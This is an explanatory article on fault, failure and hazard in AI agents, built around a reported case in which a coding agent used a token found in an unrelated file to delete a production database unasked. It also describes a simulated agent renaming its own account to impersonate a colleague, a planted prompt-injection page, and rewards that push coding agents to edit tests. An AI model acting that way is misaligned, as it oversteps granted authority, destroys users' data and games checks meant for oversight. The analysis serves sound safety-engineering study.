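# Faults, Failures, Hazards and Containment in AI Systems

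## What an AI system consists of, and where its boundary lies

Fault, failure and hazard are terms from reliability and safety engineering that researchers now also apply to AI systems, particularly AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling online services, often with nobody watching each step. Roughly, a fault is the cause of something going wrong inside a system, a failure occurs when the system stops delivering what it should, and a hazard is a dangerous condition of the whole arrangement that can lead to a loss, such as destroyed data. Containment means limiting how far the damage can spread. Using any of these terms requires first deciding what counts as "the system", which is difficult for an AI agent because it has many parts and different people own them.

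### The parts of a deployed agent

The central component of an AI system is the model, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a callable learned function from a context (the text, images or video it receives) to an output. A model can output a string that is a valid delete command, but the string deletes nothing until other software runs it.

That other software is the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires four things at runtime: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and control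 mechanisms such as limits and verification. A bare script that gives a model a command line and no limits fails this stricter test, though it would count as a poor harness under the broader definition. The broader definition is more useful for studying accidents, because the missing limits are often what an investigator wants to find.

In each cycle, the harness assembles the context from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's task, retrieved files, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps. It then interprets the model's output as an action, executes it if the permission settings allow, and adds the result to the context for the next cycle. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists the kinds of action available: function calls, shell commands, browser actions, file operations, requests to online services, and calls to other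 agents. The survey also notes that a better harness can improve an agent's performance without a change to the model.

Safety also seems to depend on the combination of harness and model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues tested 20 such pairings in 6,560 trials on tasks with planted risks. Safety varied with the pairing. In 66 per cent of the trials the agent both triggered an unsafe signal and completed its task, so completing a task is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Because the risks were planted, the results are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. A difference between pairings also does not by itself show how much is due to the harness and how much to the model.

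An agent acts through tools, and its credentials help determine what it can do with them. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of authority, so the same command can be harmless with one token and destructive with another. Jarmak counts an agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and delegated tokens among its effective capabilities, along with any service that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt removes none of these. Sandboxes and permissions are separate restrictions, though people often confuse them. A sandbox sets limits that the surrounding software enforces, whereas permissions determine which actions within those limits the agent may take without asking. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the two can fail independently. For example, an agent that asks before every deletion may still run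 on a machine where nothing would block a deletion.

An AI system also includes stored state, meaning the files, task lists and notes that outlast a single call to the model. Jarmak retells a practitioner's story about an agent that resumed an interrupted job. The agent inherited a nearly finished task list from an earlier attempt that had changed nothing, ticked off the remaining steps, and reported the job complete, again without changing anything. The model may not have been at fault, because the list was wrong before the model received it. Other agents can also pass on bad inputs. In Jarmak's own system, one mistake by a coordinating program gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code.

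Human approvers are also part of the system, and what they can catch depends on what the harness shows them. People who are asked only for permission to "continue" can't tell what they are approving, and people who see many nearly identical requests in a row learn to approve by reflex. The last parts are the services the agent acts on, such as code hosts, databases and cloud providers. Each has its own rules about what a valid request may do, and most belong to other companies.

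### System, environment, service and specification

The vocabulary for drawing a boundary around some of these parts is older than AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set it out as a minimum consensus among several engineering specialties. It defines a system as any entity that interacts with other entities, including people and the physical world. Those other entities make up the system's environment, and the system boundary is the common frontier between the system and its environment. Every component of a system is itself a system, down to the level at which the analyst no longer cares about the inner structure.

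The definitions therefore do not determine where a system's boundary lies. They apply equally well to a model, an agent, and a company with all its staff and suppliers.

A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, where a user is any other system that receives the service. A system can be both a provider and a user. A coding agent, for example, provides a service to the developer who set the task and uses the service of a database provider. A system's function is what its designers intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. A service can fail by departing from the specification or by complying with a specification that did not adequately describe the function.

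The second way matters a great deal for an agent, even if it may look like a technicality for conventional software. Nobody writes a full functional specification for a request like "fix the test environment". In its place are the user's prompt, the system prompt, the project's rules and the documentation of each service, all written by different people, along with expectations that nobody wrote down because no competent engineer would need them in writing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a mild example, in which a request for "a concise summary" leaves more room for interpretation than a request for three sentences. Instructions can also leave it unclear whether an agent may delete something.

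### The loss of a database and its backups

The running example from here on is a case that Jarmak recounts briefly. In spring 2026, a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a production database (the live one that a business runs on) in nine seconds, and that the backups were unrecoverable because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store. The source is a Reddit thread from May 2026 whose title mentions the cloud provider Railway and the nine seconds. Both details match an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026, so the thread is almost certainly about the same event.

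Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system in which developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also authorised deletions. Without being asked to delete anything, the agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, or unit of disk storage, that held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup that PocketOS could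 restore was three months old. The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account matches Crane's on the request but differs on much of the rest. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the request carried a valid token and that the interface treated it like any other request. Deletions made through Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through this older interface took effect at once. Crane had complained that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the token creation process made the broadest one the easiest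 to get. This answers only part of the complaint, because Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, and none of the three narrower kinds, as described, would allow domain changes while refusing deletions.

More important, the data was recovered. Railway held separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of it, dated 27 April. Jarmak's statement that the backups could not be recovered was therefore out of date by the time of the Reddit thread.

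Jarmak's account of the mechanism also differs from Crane's, and the difference affects whether a second credential would protect the backups. It would if the backups were in a separate store that the first credential could also open, but not if they were inside the volume, because deleting the volume would delete them too.

In the simplified running example, a company asks a coding agent to clean up a test database. The agent's credential also works on the production database and the backups, and the agent deletes both.

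| | What the accounts report | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging, with no deletion requested | Cleaning up a test database, so some deletion is part of the job |
| Credential | A token for web domains, which the agent found in an unrelated file | A credential that the company issued to the agent for the test database |
| Backups | In the same volume, by Crane's account; in a store that the same credentials reached, by Jarmak's | In a separate store that the same credential reaches |
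| Recovery | Railway restored the data within days | No further copy exists |

The clean-up task is an addition, but a plausible one. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to erase the live system instead of just removing duplicates. This also deleted years of course data, which support staff at Amazon's cloud service helped him restore.

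### Whose failure it was

In the PocketOS case, whether the system failed depends heavily on where its boundary is drawn. If the system is the model alone, its environment includes the harness, the token and Railway, and the nearest thing to its specification is the instructions in its context. Crane holds that the agent broke explicit safety rules, and cites as proof a "confession" it generated when he asked for an explanation. But the rule on destructive actions quoted in the confession is about commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a web request to a cloud provider. The output therefore complied with the letter of that rule but, on any sensible reading, violated its purpose. The confession also mentions a rule against guessing and includes an admission that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That admission deserves some caution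 because, as Jarmak observes, an agent's report about itself is a product of its current context, not an independent measurement of what happened.

If the boundary is widened to the whole agent, the failure is clear, because the agent's service was a piece of work in staging and it deleted a production volume. It is still unclear whether the token belongs inside the boundary. Nobody had issued it to the agent, but it was in a file the agent could read. Ezell and colleagues would probably place it outside, because they class training, system prompts and harness code as system factors, and tools, including excessive access to them, as part of the context. They admit that the line can blur, and advise analysts to put each factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy. This is good advice for an engineer but less helpful in a dispute over responsibility, where each party will prefer the placement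 that suits it.

We can also treat Railway as the system. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in a support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the documentation described such deletions as permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. By that specification, Railway's service did not fail on 24 April either. But Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and the company soon changed the interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours. This looks like a failure of the second kind, in which the service matched its specification but the specification was wrong.

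None of this matters to the car-rental firms, which had paid PocketOS for a booking service that, on Saturday morning, had lost three months of bookings. Jarmak argues for a similarly wide boundary around coding agents in general, because the promise of reliability applies to the whole arrangement of schedulers, data stores, checks and workers, and the agent is only one of the workers. A wide boundary makes it hard for anyone to deny responsibility for a part, but it gives very little indication of which part to change, so the analyst also has to draw narrower boundaries within it.

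The two chief executives predictably drew the system's boundary in ways that left most of their own companies outside it. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup architecture. Cooper, in the statement that Leib quotes, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Crane's company, PocketOS, had stored the token, and Cooper's company, Railway, had built the interface. Saying that "the system failed" means little unless the speaker identifies the system and the specification it failed to meet.

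In the running example, the agent consists of the model, the harness and the credential that the company issued. The databases and backups belong to the agent's environment, and all of these are part of the company's operation. The overbroad credential is the obvious candidate for the fault. The failure occurred when the agent deleted production data, although its task covered only test data. The hazard was that one credential could erase the live data and every copy of it, a condition that may have existed for months before anyone gave the agent a task.

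The fault, the failure and the loss of data each call for a different control. Narrowing the credential removes the fault. A check that compares the target of each deletion with the task can prevent the failure even if the credential stays broad. A backup under an authority that the agent cannot reach would save the data if somebody issued the wrong credential and the check missed the deletion.

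## How a fault becomes an error and then a failure

The credential in the running example was too broad from the day the company issued it, but for months this made no difference. Avižienis and colleagues would call the overly broad credential a dormant fault, meaning one that is not causing an error. A fault becomes active when it causes one. Most faults inside a system alternate between dormant and active, so a long run of trouble-free work is weak evidence that a system has no faults.

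### From a dormant fault to a failure

They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so calling something a fault is always a judgement. An error is a part of the system's state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. For an agent, that state includes the context, the task list and any notes it keeps between sessions. A failure is an event at the service interface, the part of the system's boundary where users receive the service. Laprie, who co-wrote that definition, names the steps in between in his later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. Activation leads from a fault to an error, propagation from the error to a failure, and causation from the failure to a fault in another system.

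In the running example, suppose the agent begins the clean-up by asking the database provider for every database its credential can open, then treats the reply as the list of databases to delete. All its earlier jobs had named a single test database, so the credential's extra scope had never been used. The new request is an activation pattern, an input that activates a dormant fault. The reply includes the production database and the backups, and once they are on the deletion list, the agent contains an error. The model turns the list into a plan and the plan into delete commands, so the first error produces others inside the agent. The failure occurs only when the first command against the production database takes effect.

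An investigator could just as well blame the agent's assumption that it may delete anything it can open. The investigator doesn't have to choose between them, because several faults often contribute to one failure.

Many errors never cause a failure. Whether one does depends partly on the system's structure, especially its redundancy. The company might add redundancy deliberately by running a program that compares each deletion with the task. Unplanned redundancy can prevent a failure too, for instance if the database software refuses to delete a database that other programs are using. The outcome also depends on the system's behaviour, since the harness might trim the list from the context before the model uses it. An error is latent until a message or signal indicates that it is there.

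*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a production agent system, describes a case with all three steps. A logging bug saved an HTTP 400 page, a web server's notice that it had rejected a request, into a cache. The language model that read the cache found error text instead of signals and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system then sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. The bug was the fault, the page in the cache was the error, and the delivery of the digest was the failure.

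Avižienis and colleagues would class it as an unsignalled content failure, because the content was wrong and no warning came with it. *When Errors Become Narratives* coins the term "fail-plausible" for this behaviour and calls it the dominant class of failure in agents built on language models. Only four of the 22 incidents fit the description, which is too few to support "dominant", although failures that look like normal output are also the most likely to be missed in a count.

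### One component's failure is the next one's fault

Because every component is itself a system, the chain repeats at each level. In the digest case, the logging component failed when it wrote the wrong page to the cache. That failure was an external fault for the model, which relied on the cache. The model's false analysis was then a failure of the model and a fault for the software that delivers digests. The same event can be a failure on one side of a boundary and a fault on the other, so two people who use different words for it may not disagree. In the running example, the deletion is a failure of the agent and a fault for the company's booking service, which fails when customers find their bookings gone.

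The same recursion appears in other fields. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated driving, reproduces a car-safety standard under which a subsystem in an error state can be a fault for the whole system. This is slightly looser than the 2004 account, in which the subsystem must deliver incorrect service before it affects anything outside itself.

An external fault can cause an error only if the system already has an internal fault that allows it, called a vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of an exploit, a script that an intruder uses to take advantage of a software flaw, such as a program's failure to check how much data it is receiving (an unchecked buffer). They compare this to radiation that disturbs a circuit because the circuit lacks shielding.

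For agents, the obvious case is prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in a web page or document that the agent will read. A page that tells its reader to email the company's passwords to a stranger is harmless to a search engine but dangerous to a vulnerable agent. The vulnerability is the combination of a harness that puts the page into the same context as the user's task, a model that may follow instructions from either, and credentials that give access to both the passwords and an email account.

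Developers can fix an unchecked buffer without removing anything users want. This vulnerability is harder to remove because customers often pay for an agent that reads documents and acts on what it finds in them. Avižienis and colleagues allowed for vulnerabilities that developers deliberately accept because of cost or usability.

The argument also applies to the service that receives the command. The agent's delete command is an external fault for the database provider, and it can destroy data only if the provider carries out such commands immediately. Railway removed this vulnerability by delaying every deletion for 48 hours, without changing any agent.

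### Eight viewpoints for classifying a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. Of the 256 combinations, they judge 31 likely. Many of the others make no sense. Cosmic radiation, for example, has no objective, intent or competence. For malicious faults, the classification omits intent and capability because the objective already covers them. The 31 combinations form three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults (which affect hardware) and interaction faults (which come from outside during use).

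The table classifies four faults in AI systems by the eight viewpoints. None of the four appears in the 2004 paper, so the classifications are analogies. An injected instruction resembles an exploit, and a wrong permission resembles what the paper calls a configuration fault, a wrong setting made while the system is in use.

| Viewpoint | Mislabelled training data | Reward that favours the wrong behaviour | Injected instruction | Wrong permission |
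|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation: development or operation | Development | Development | Operation | Operation |
| System boundary: internal or external | Internal | Internal | External | External in origin, internal once set |
| Cause: natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension: hardware or software | Software | Software | Software | Software |
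| Objective: malicious or not | Not malicious | Not malicious | Malicious | Not malicious |
| Intent: deliberate or not | Not deliberate | Usually deliberate | Does not apply | Either |
| Capability: accident or incompetence | Either | Either | Does not apply | Either |
| Persistence: permanent or transient | Permanent | Permanent | Transient, unless the agent stores it | Permanent until someone corrects it |

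A fault caused by mislabelled data can stay dormant for a long time. If labellers confused cyclists with pedestrians in the night-time pictures of a set of road photographs, a model trained on the set may work well until somebody uses it after dark. If a saboteur had swapped the labels, the fault would be malicious and classed with Trojan horses, even though the trained model might be identical.

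Avižienis and colleagues call a fault deliberate when it comes from an intended decision, often a trade-off, that turns out to be wrong, and the person who made it didn't realise at the time that it was a fault. A badly chosen reward, the score that a model learns to maximise in training, is a deliberate fault in this sense. For example, a developer may decide to reward a coding agent for passing tests without wanting it to learn to edit them. Avižienis and colleagues add that people often recognise deliberate faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably, which is a good description of how developers find out about a bad reward. A typing mistake in the code that computes the reward would be a non-deliberate fault.

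The wrong permission fits least well. Configuration faults are interaction faults, which the paper counts as external because they come from someone or something in the system's surroundings. But the setting an administrator leaves behind is inside the system, where it can be a vulnerability for months. It seems best to treat the act and the setting separately, since training the administrator addresses the first and regular permission audits address the second.

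Two rows of the table have the same value in every column because the scheme also has to cover failing chips and power surges. Phase, boundary and objective are more useful for AI systems, since they help identify who could have prevented the fault. Capability is the most contentious viewpoint. When a loss is serious, Avižienis and colleagues would have a board of inquiry or a court decide whether the cause was an honest accident or a lack of professional competence. The list of viewpoints is not fixed. Laprie's slides put deliberate, accidental and incompetence faults under one heading and add several new ones.

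### The same words in another order

Much of software engineering uses the words differently. In the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017), the first sense of "fault" is a "manifestation of an error in software", and the first sense of "error" is a human action that produces an incorrect result. A person makes an error, which leaves a fault in the program, and the fault can cause a failure when the program encounters it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adopts this usage and urges people who assess AI systems to do the same, but concedes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards and fields.

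The running example looks like this in the two vocabularies:

| What happens | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE, first senses |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer gives the credential too broad a scope | Fault (the act of misconfiguring) | Error |
| The credential keeps that scope for months | Dormant fault | Fault |
| The agent's deletion list includes the production database | Error | No separate term |
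| The agent deletes the production database | Failure | Failure |

If the engineer issued the credential in January and the agent ran in April, a report that "the error occurred in January" is correct in only one of the two vocabularies. A manager who asks for better "error detection" could get either a review of the engineers' work or a monitor on the agent's context.

The standard contains both usages, so it does not settle the matter. Its third sense of "error" is an erroneous state of the system, and its fifth sense of "fault" is a defect that could result in an error if something activates it. These two senses follow the 2004 order. Khlaaf's definition of an error combines the first and third senses, covering both human actions and erroneous states. But the agent's deletion list is an erroneous state that arose after the fault, so the fault cannot be a manifestation of it. The definitions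 form a consistent sequence only if "error" means the human action.

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, follows the 2004 order in its entry *fault* (2017), which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that could lead to an error. IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, quotes a document on safety systems in which the failure comes first and results in a fault. In that usage, a pump fails when it seizes, and its seized state is a fault until someone repairs the pump.

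The ISO/IEC/IEEE usage has one advantage, a word for the human slip alone, while the 2004 usage has a word for the wrong state inside a running system. The latter seems more valuable for agents, because an agent may carry a false belief through dozens of steps before acting on it, and anyone who wants to intervene in that time needs a name for what to look for.

### What learned models make difficult

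In both vocabularies, a failure is a departure from something, usually a specification, but an agent's task seldom has a complete one. Avižienis and colleagues partly foresaw this, accepting that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, try to fill the gap with a specification for each task, consisting of the outcome to be reached, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent is authorised to take, and a budget.

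They apply it to a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for an answer for its remaining 81 turns.

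The agent clearly did not achieve the required outcome, because it never copied the code. Wang and colleagues also hold that the renaming was unauthorised. They are surely right, but this judgement depends on how they read the task, because the agent's account had permission to rename users. An analyst who writes the specification after seeing the run can hardly avoid some influence from hindsight.

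The fault is also hard to locate. With conventional software, an engineer can often identify the smallest code change that would have prevented the failure. A model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusted together. Nobody chose their individual values, so no particular weight deviates from a design. The analyst has to pick a fault from the training data, the reward, the prompt, the choice of model for the job, or a particular step in the run.

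Wang and colleagues define a fault as a "candidate cause" of an error and look for the earliest one whose consequences reach the final failure. Here, that fault is the step containing the decision to rename the account. By the recursion described above, this decision is a failure of the model and a fault only for the agent around it. Identifying the step is enough to build a check into the harness, but it doesn't help with retraining the model, because the cause inside the model is still unknown.

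A model can also respond differently to the same request at different times, so its faults may be hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults "elusive" and those that can be activated reproducibly "solid". They thought that most development faults remaining in large software were elusive because the conditions that activate them are so intricate. However, Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove. By that reasoning, a model does not fail at random like a worn-out component, and running the agent again may avoid the failure once but does not remove the fault.

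Stored text causes a different problem, because conventional integrity checks confirm only that an item is unchanged since the system stored it. Wang and colleagues point out that an unchanged item in an agent's store may still be false, since these checks don't cover its source or meaning. The cached page in the digest case may have been a perfect copy of what the server sent. Likewise, the company in the running example might keep a note wrongly saying that the agent's credential opens only the test database. The note would pass any test for corruption, and the agent would have no reason to doubt it. Somebody would have to compare the note with the credential's actual scope to find the error.

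### The faults that developers report

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger studies of how common different faults are in practice. The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software projects, for agent projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 reported issues. Restricting the search to Python and checking the results by hand left 40 projects. They collected closed issues and merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) and used the language model GPT-4.1 to discard those that did not concern a fault. On 68 items that the researchers had labelled, the model was right 83 per cent of the time and caught 97 per cent of the real faults.

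This left 13,602 items. They sampled 385 of them, in proportion to the number from each of four kinds of project, so 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. Two researchers read the sample in batches of 25 and developed the categories from the items themselves. They ended with 34 types of fault in 14 categories and four broad groups.

The largest group is infrastructure and reliability, with 155 faults, followed by agent reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools and integration with 62. These add up to 370, not 385, so any shares are approximate. The largest single category is the management of software dependencies and environments, with 72 faults, followed by the interpretation of inputs, with 59. The most frequent root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28 per cent, and changes in a project's dependencies, at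 22 per cent. Many of these are ordinary software faults that are not specific to agents.

Some of them show the recursion at a small scale. In one project, a function returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values, and that component crashed. The researchers also looked for root causes and symptoms that tend to occur together. Dependency drift was the root cause in 26 of the 28 cases in which a dependency would not install. No pattern was as reliable for the 24 cases in which agents behaved strangely, half of which traced back to how the agent's state was managed. The researchers note that these co-occurrences do not prove causation.

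Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 developers, who rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. About 84 per cent said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience, but several named problems it left out, including output that is well formed but logically wrong, agents that misunderstand one another, and workflows that get stuck waiting for a human's approval.

The way faults entered the sample probably explains these omissions. Somebody had to notice a fault and report it or submit a repair, and the project had to accept the repair or close the issue. The filtering removed reports that nobody could reproduce, so elusive faults are underrepresented. It also removed users' own mistakes, such as setting up an environment wrongly. The sample therefore gives a good picture of solid, obvious faults in the code of popular open-source projects, usually ones that cause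 a crash or a rejected input. It doesn't reliably show how often deployed agents fail or which faults lead to the worst losses.

Such a sample can miss failures like the digest about a crisis at Hugging Face, where the user received a fluent report and no error message. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses a wider range of sources, building its categories from 397 failure records in the research literature and then refining them on 1,196 episodes from GitHub. The literature may include failures that no user reported, but most of the evidence still comes from GitHub.

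The overbroad credential would almost certainly be absent from Shah and colleagues' sample. They attribute five faults to misconfigured credentials, which they describe as missing, invalid or insufficiently scoped. Each of these problems stops an agent from working, which gives someone a reason to complain, whereas a credential with too much scope never blocks anything. Even if the company had reported the problem after the deletion, the project's maintainers could reasonably have closed the report as a user's mistake.

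## Why a failure is not the same as a hazard

In the running example, a search for failures in the months before the deletion would have found none, although the overbroad credential was already there. System safety engineers therefore start by listing the losses people want to avoid, then look for the conditions that could produce them, whether or not any part has failed.

### Loss, hazard and risk

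In their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as an outcome that involves something stakeholders value and that they find unacceptable. Examples include a death, a leak of sensitive information and a failed mission. Stakeholders choose which losses to consider before the analysis begins. In the running example, the obvious one is the permanent loss of customers' bookings.

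A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even when the wind carries the gas away from people. Engineers can't control the wind, but they have some control over the release, which is why Leveson and Thomas place hazards inside the system boundary. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not, even though flying can lead to a crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

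Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a component when describing a hazard, since "brake failure" is only one possible cause of a dangerous state. By this rule, the agent's overbroad credential is a cause, and the hazard is that a single command can destroy the production data and every copy of it. This wording also covers causes unrelated to the agent, such as an administrator's typing mistake.

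Risk combines the probability of a hazard turning into harm with the severity of that harm. Khlaaf ranks hazards on a grid with five levels of frequency and four of severity. For example, she rates language model output that is biased against some groups as critical in severity and occasional in frequency. In the running example, the hazard was the same from the day the company issued the credential, but the risk rose when somebody asked the agent to clean up, because deleting databases was now part of its job. It is hard to say how far the risk rose, because Khlaaf concedes that estimating such probabilities is an open problem for machine learning, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An analyst can therefore be sure that a hazard exists and still have little idea of the risk.

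### Four combinations of failure and hazard

Failures and hazards can each occur without the other. The table gives a hypothetical example of each combination.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | An agent that should tidy a private code store makes it public, with customers' passwords inside. | An agent deletes the wrong test database, but both databases are disposable copies on an isolated machine. |
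| **No failure** | One agent pauses backups while it moves a database. Another deletes backups after seven days. Both follow their instructions, and the move takes eight days. | An agent corrects a spelling mistake in a help page, as its user asked. |

The two backup agents leave the company without any backup, although both follow their specifications. Nothing is lost unless, for example, a disk breaks before the move ends. The harmless deletion's place in the table is more debatable, because it depends on which outcomes are listed as losses. Leveson and Thomas count a satellite's inability to collect scientific data as a hazard because it leads to the loss of the mission. A company that regarded a wasted afternoon as an unacceptable loss would have to count the deletion as a hazard too.

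Their handbook also describes real cases in which it is hard to find a failed component. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The local ferries triggered the device by carrying the cars with their engines off. The cars could not drive away on arrival, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks came. In a potentially more harmful case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead, as its designers had intended for such situations.

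These cases show why Leveson and Thomas object to using reliability as a measure of safety. Reliability is how consistently a system delivers its specified service. Engineers often estimate it by combining the failure probabilities of the components, but the two backup agents could have perfect records and still leave the company at risk. An agent that fails at half its jobs on an isolated machine is unreliable but fairly safe. Reliability does matter a great deal for safety when the service is itself a protection, as with a program that blocks dangerous deletions.

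### Whether anything failed on the Mars Polar Lander

The best-known case of a hazard without a component failure is probably the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on 3 December 1999. Leveson and Thomas describe how its software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, then ask which components failed, clearly expecting the answer "none". The investigation by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the Mars programme for NASA, makes that answer harder to accept.

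JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives early engine shutdown as the probable cause of the loss. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause could not be confirmed, but the investigators had little doubt about it. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and JPL found in tests that this movement could make a sensor falsely signal touchdown for up to 33 milliseconds.

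The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It did not erase the record when the signal stopped. At 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The software could now act on the recorded touchdown, and it shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. For the next Mars lander, the engineers fixed the logic by adding one line that reset the record.

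Whether the software "worked as designed" depends on which document describes the design. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited any use of the touchdown data above 12 metres, a limit that engineers later raised to 40, but the engineers left this rule out of the separate software requirements. The software therefore met the requirements its programmers were given, but acted on a reading that the spacecraft's requirements were meant to exclude. Leveson and Thomas also say that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early, but JPL found that the spacecraft's requirements demanded this, to keep the processor load constant.

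Avižienis and colleagues would call the outcome a failure under either document, since they also count it as a failure when a system complies with an inadequate specification. The lander's function was to land, and a specification that allowed it to switch off its engines in mid-air was inadequate.

Much of this dispute is about what the word "failure" means. Leveson and Thomas judge a component by its own requirements, whereas Avižienis and colleagues also judge whether those requirements suit the system's purpose. They could agree on every fact about the lander and still disagree about whether to say its software failed.

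They would still have to settle how to find such problems in advance. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts who break a system into components or chains of failures cannot identify causes like this one. The lander supports their argument less than they suggest. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and it included a premature touchdown signal. The traditional method had therefore identified the right event, but the team was reassured by the builder, Lockheed Martin, whose account of how the software would handle it was wrong.

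Better communication and testing might have corrected that account. The sensor engineer did not attend the software reviews. In June 1998, engineers tested the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were miswired and no false signal appeared. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Young, who headed an independent assessment, blamed "inadequate software design and systems tests", according to Spaceflight Now. A manager who hears that "nothing failed" could miss these problems, although Leveson and Thomas themselves attribute such accidents to flawed engineering processes.

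A broad definition of failure also can't replace the concept of a hazard, because a failure is an event and a hazard is a state. For the lander, the two began almost together, when the engines stopped above the surface. In the running example, the hazard existed for months before the failure. Calling the credential a dormant fault during that time wouldn't distinguish it from a misspelt error message, which is also a dormant fault but doesn't threaten the company's data.

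### Whether an aligned system is a safe one

The Mars Polar Lander met the software requirements its engineers wrote and was still lost. Khlaaf argues that AI systems can likewise do what their designers want and still be hazardous. Her paper appeared on the preprint site arXiv in June 2026, but she wrote it in March 2023, so its examples are models such as GPT-3 and Bard, and it has little on agents.

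Khlaaf objects to using "safety" to mean value alignment, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent or needs. Khlaaf reasons that intent and needs are subjective human values, so alignment is a kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the natural environment or property. A system can cause such harm while doing exactly what its designers intended, so evidence that it meets their intent is not evidence that it is safe.

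She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the correct lane by cutting in front of cyclists meets the first requirement but violates the second.

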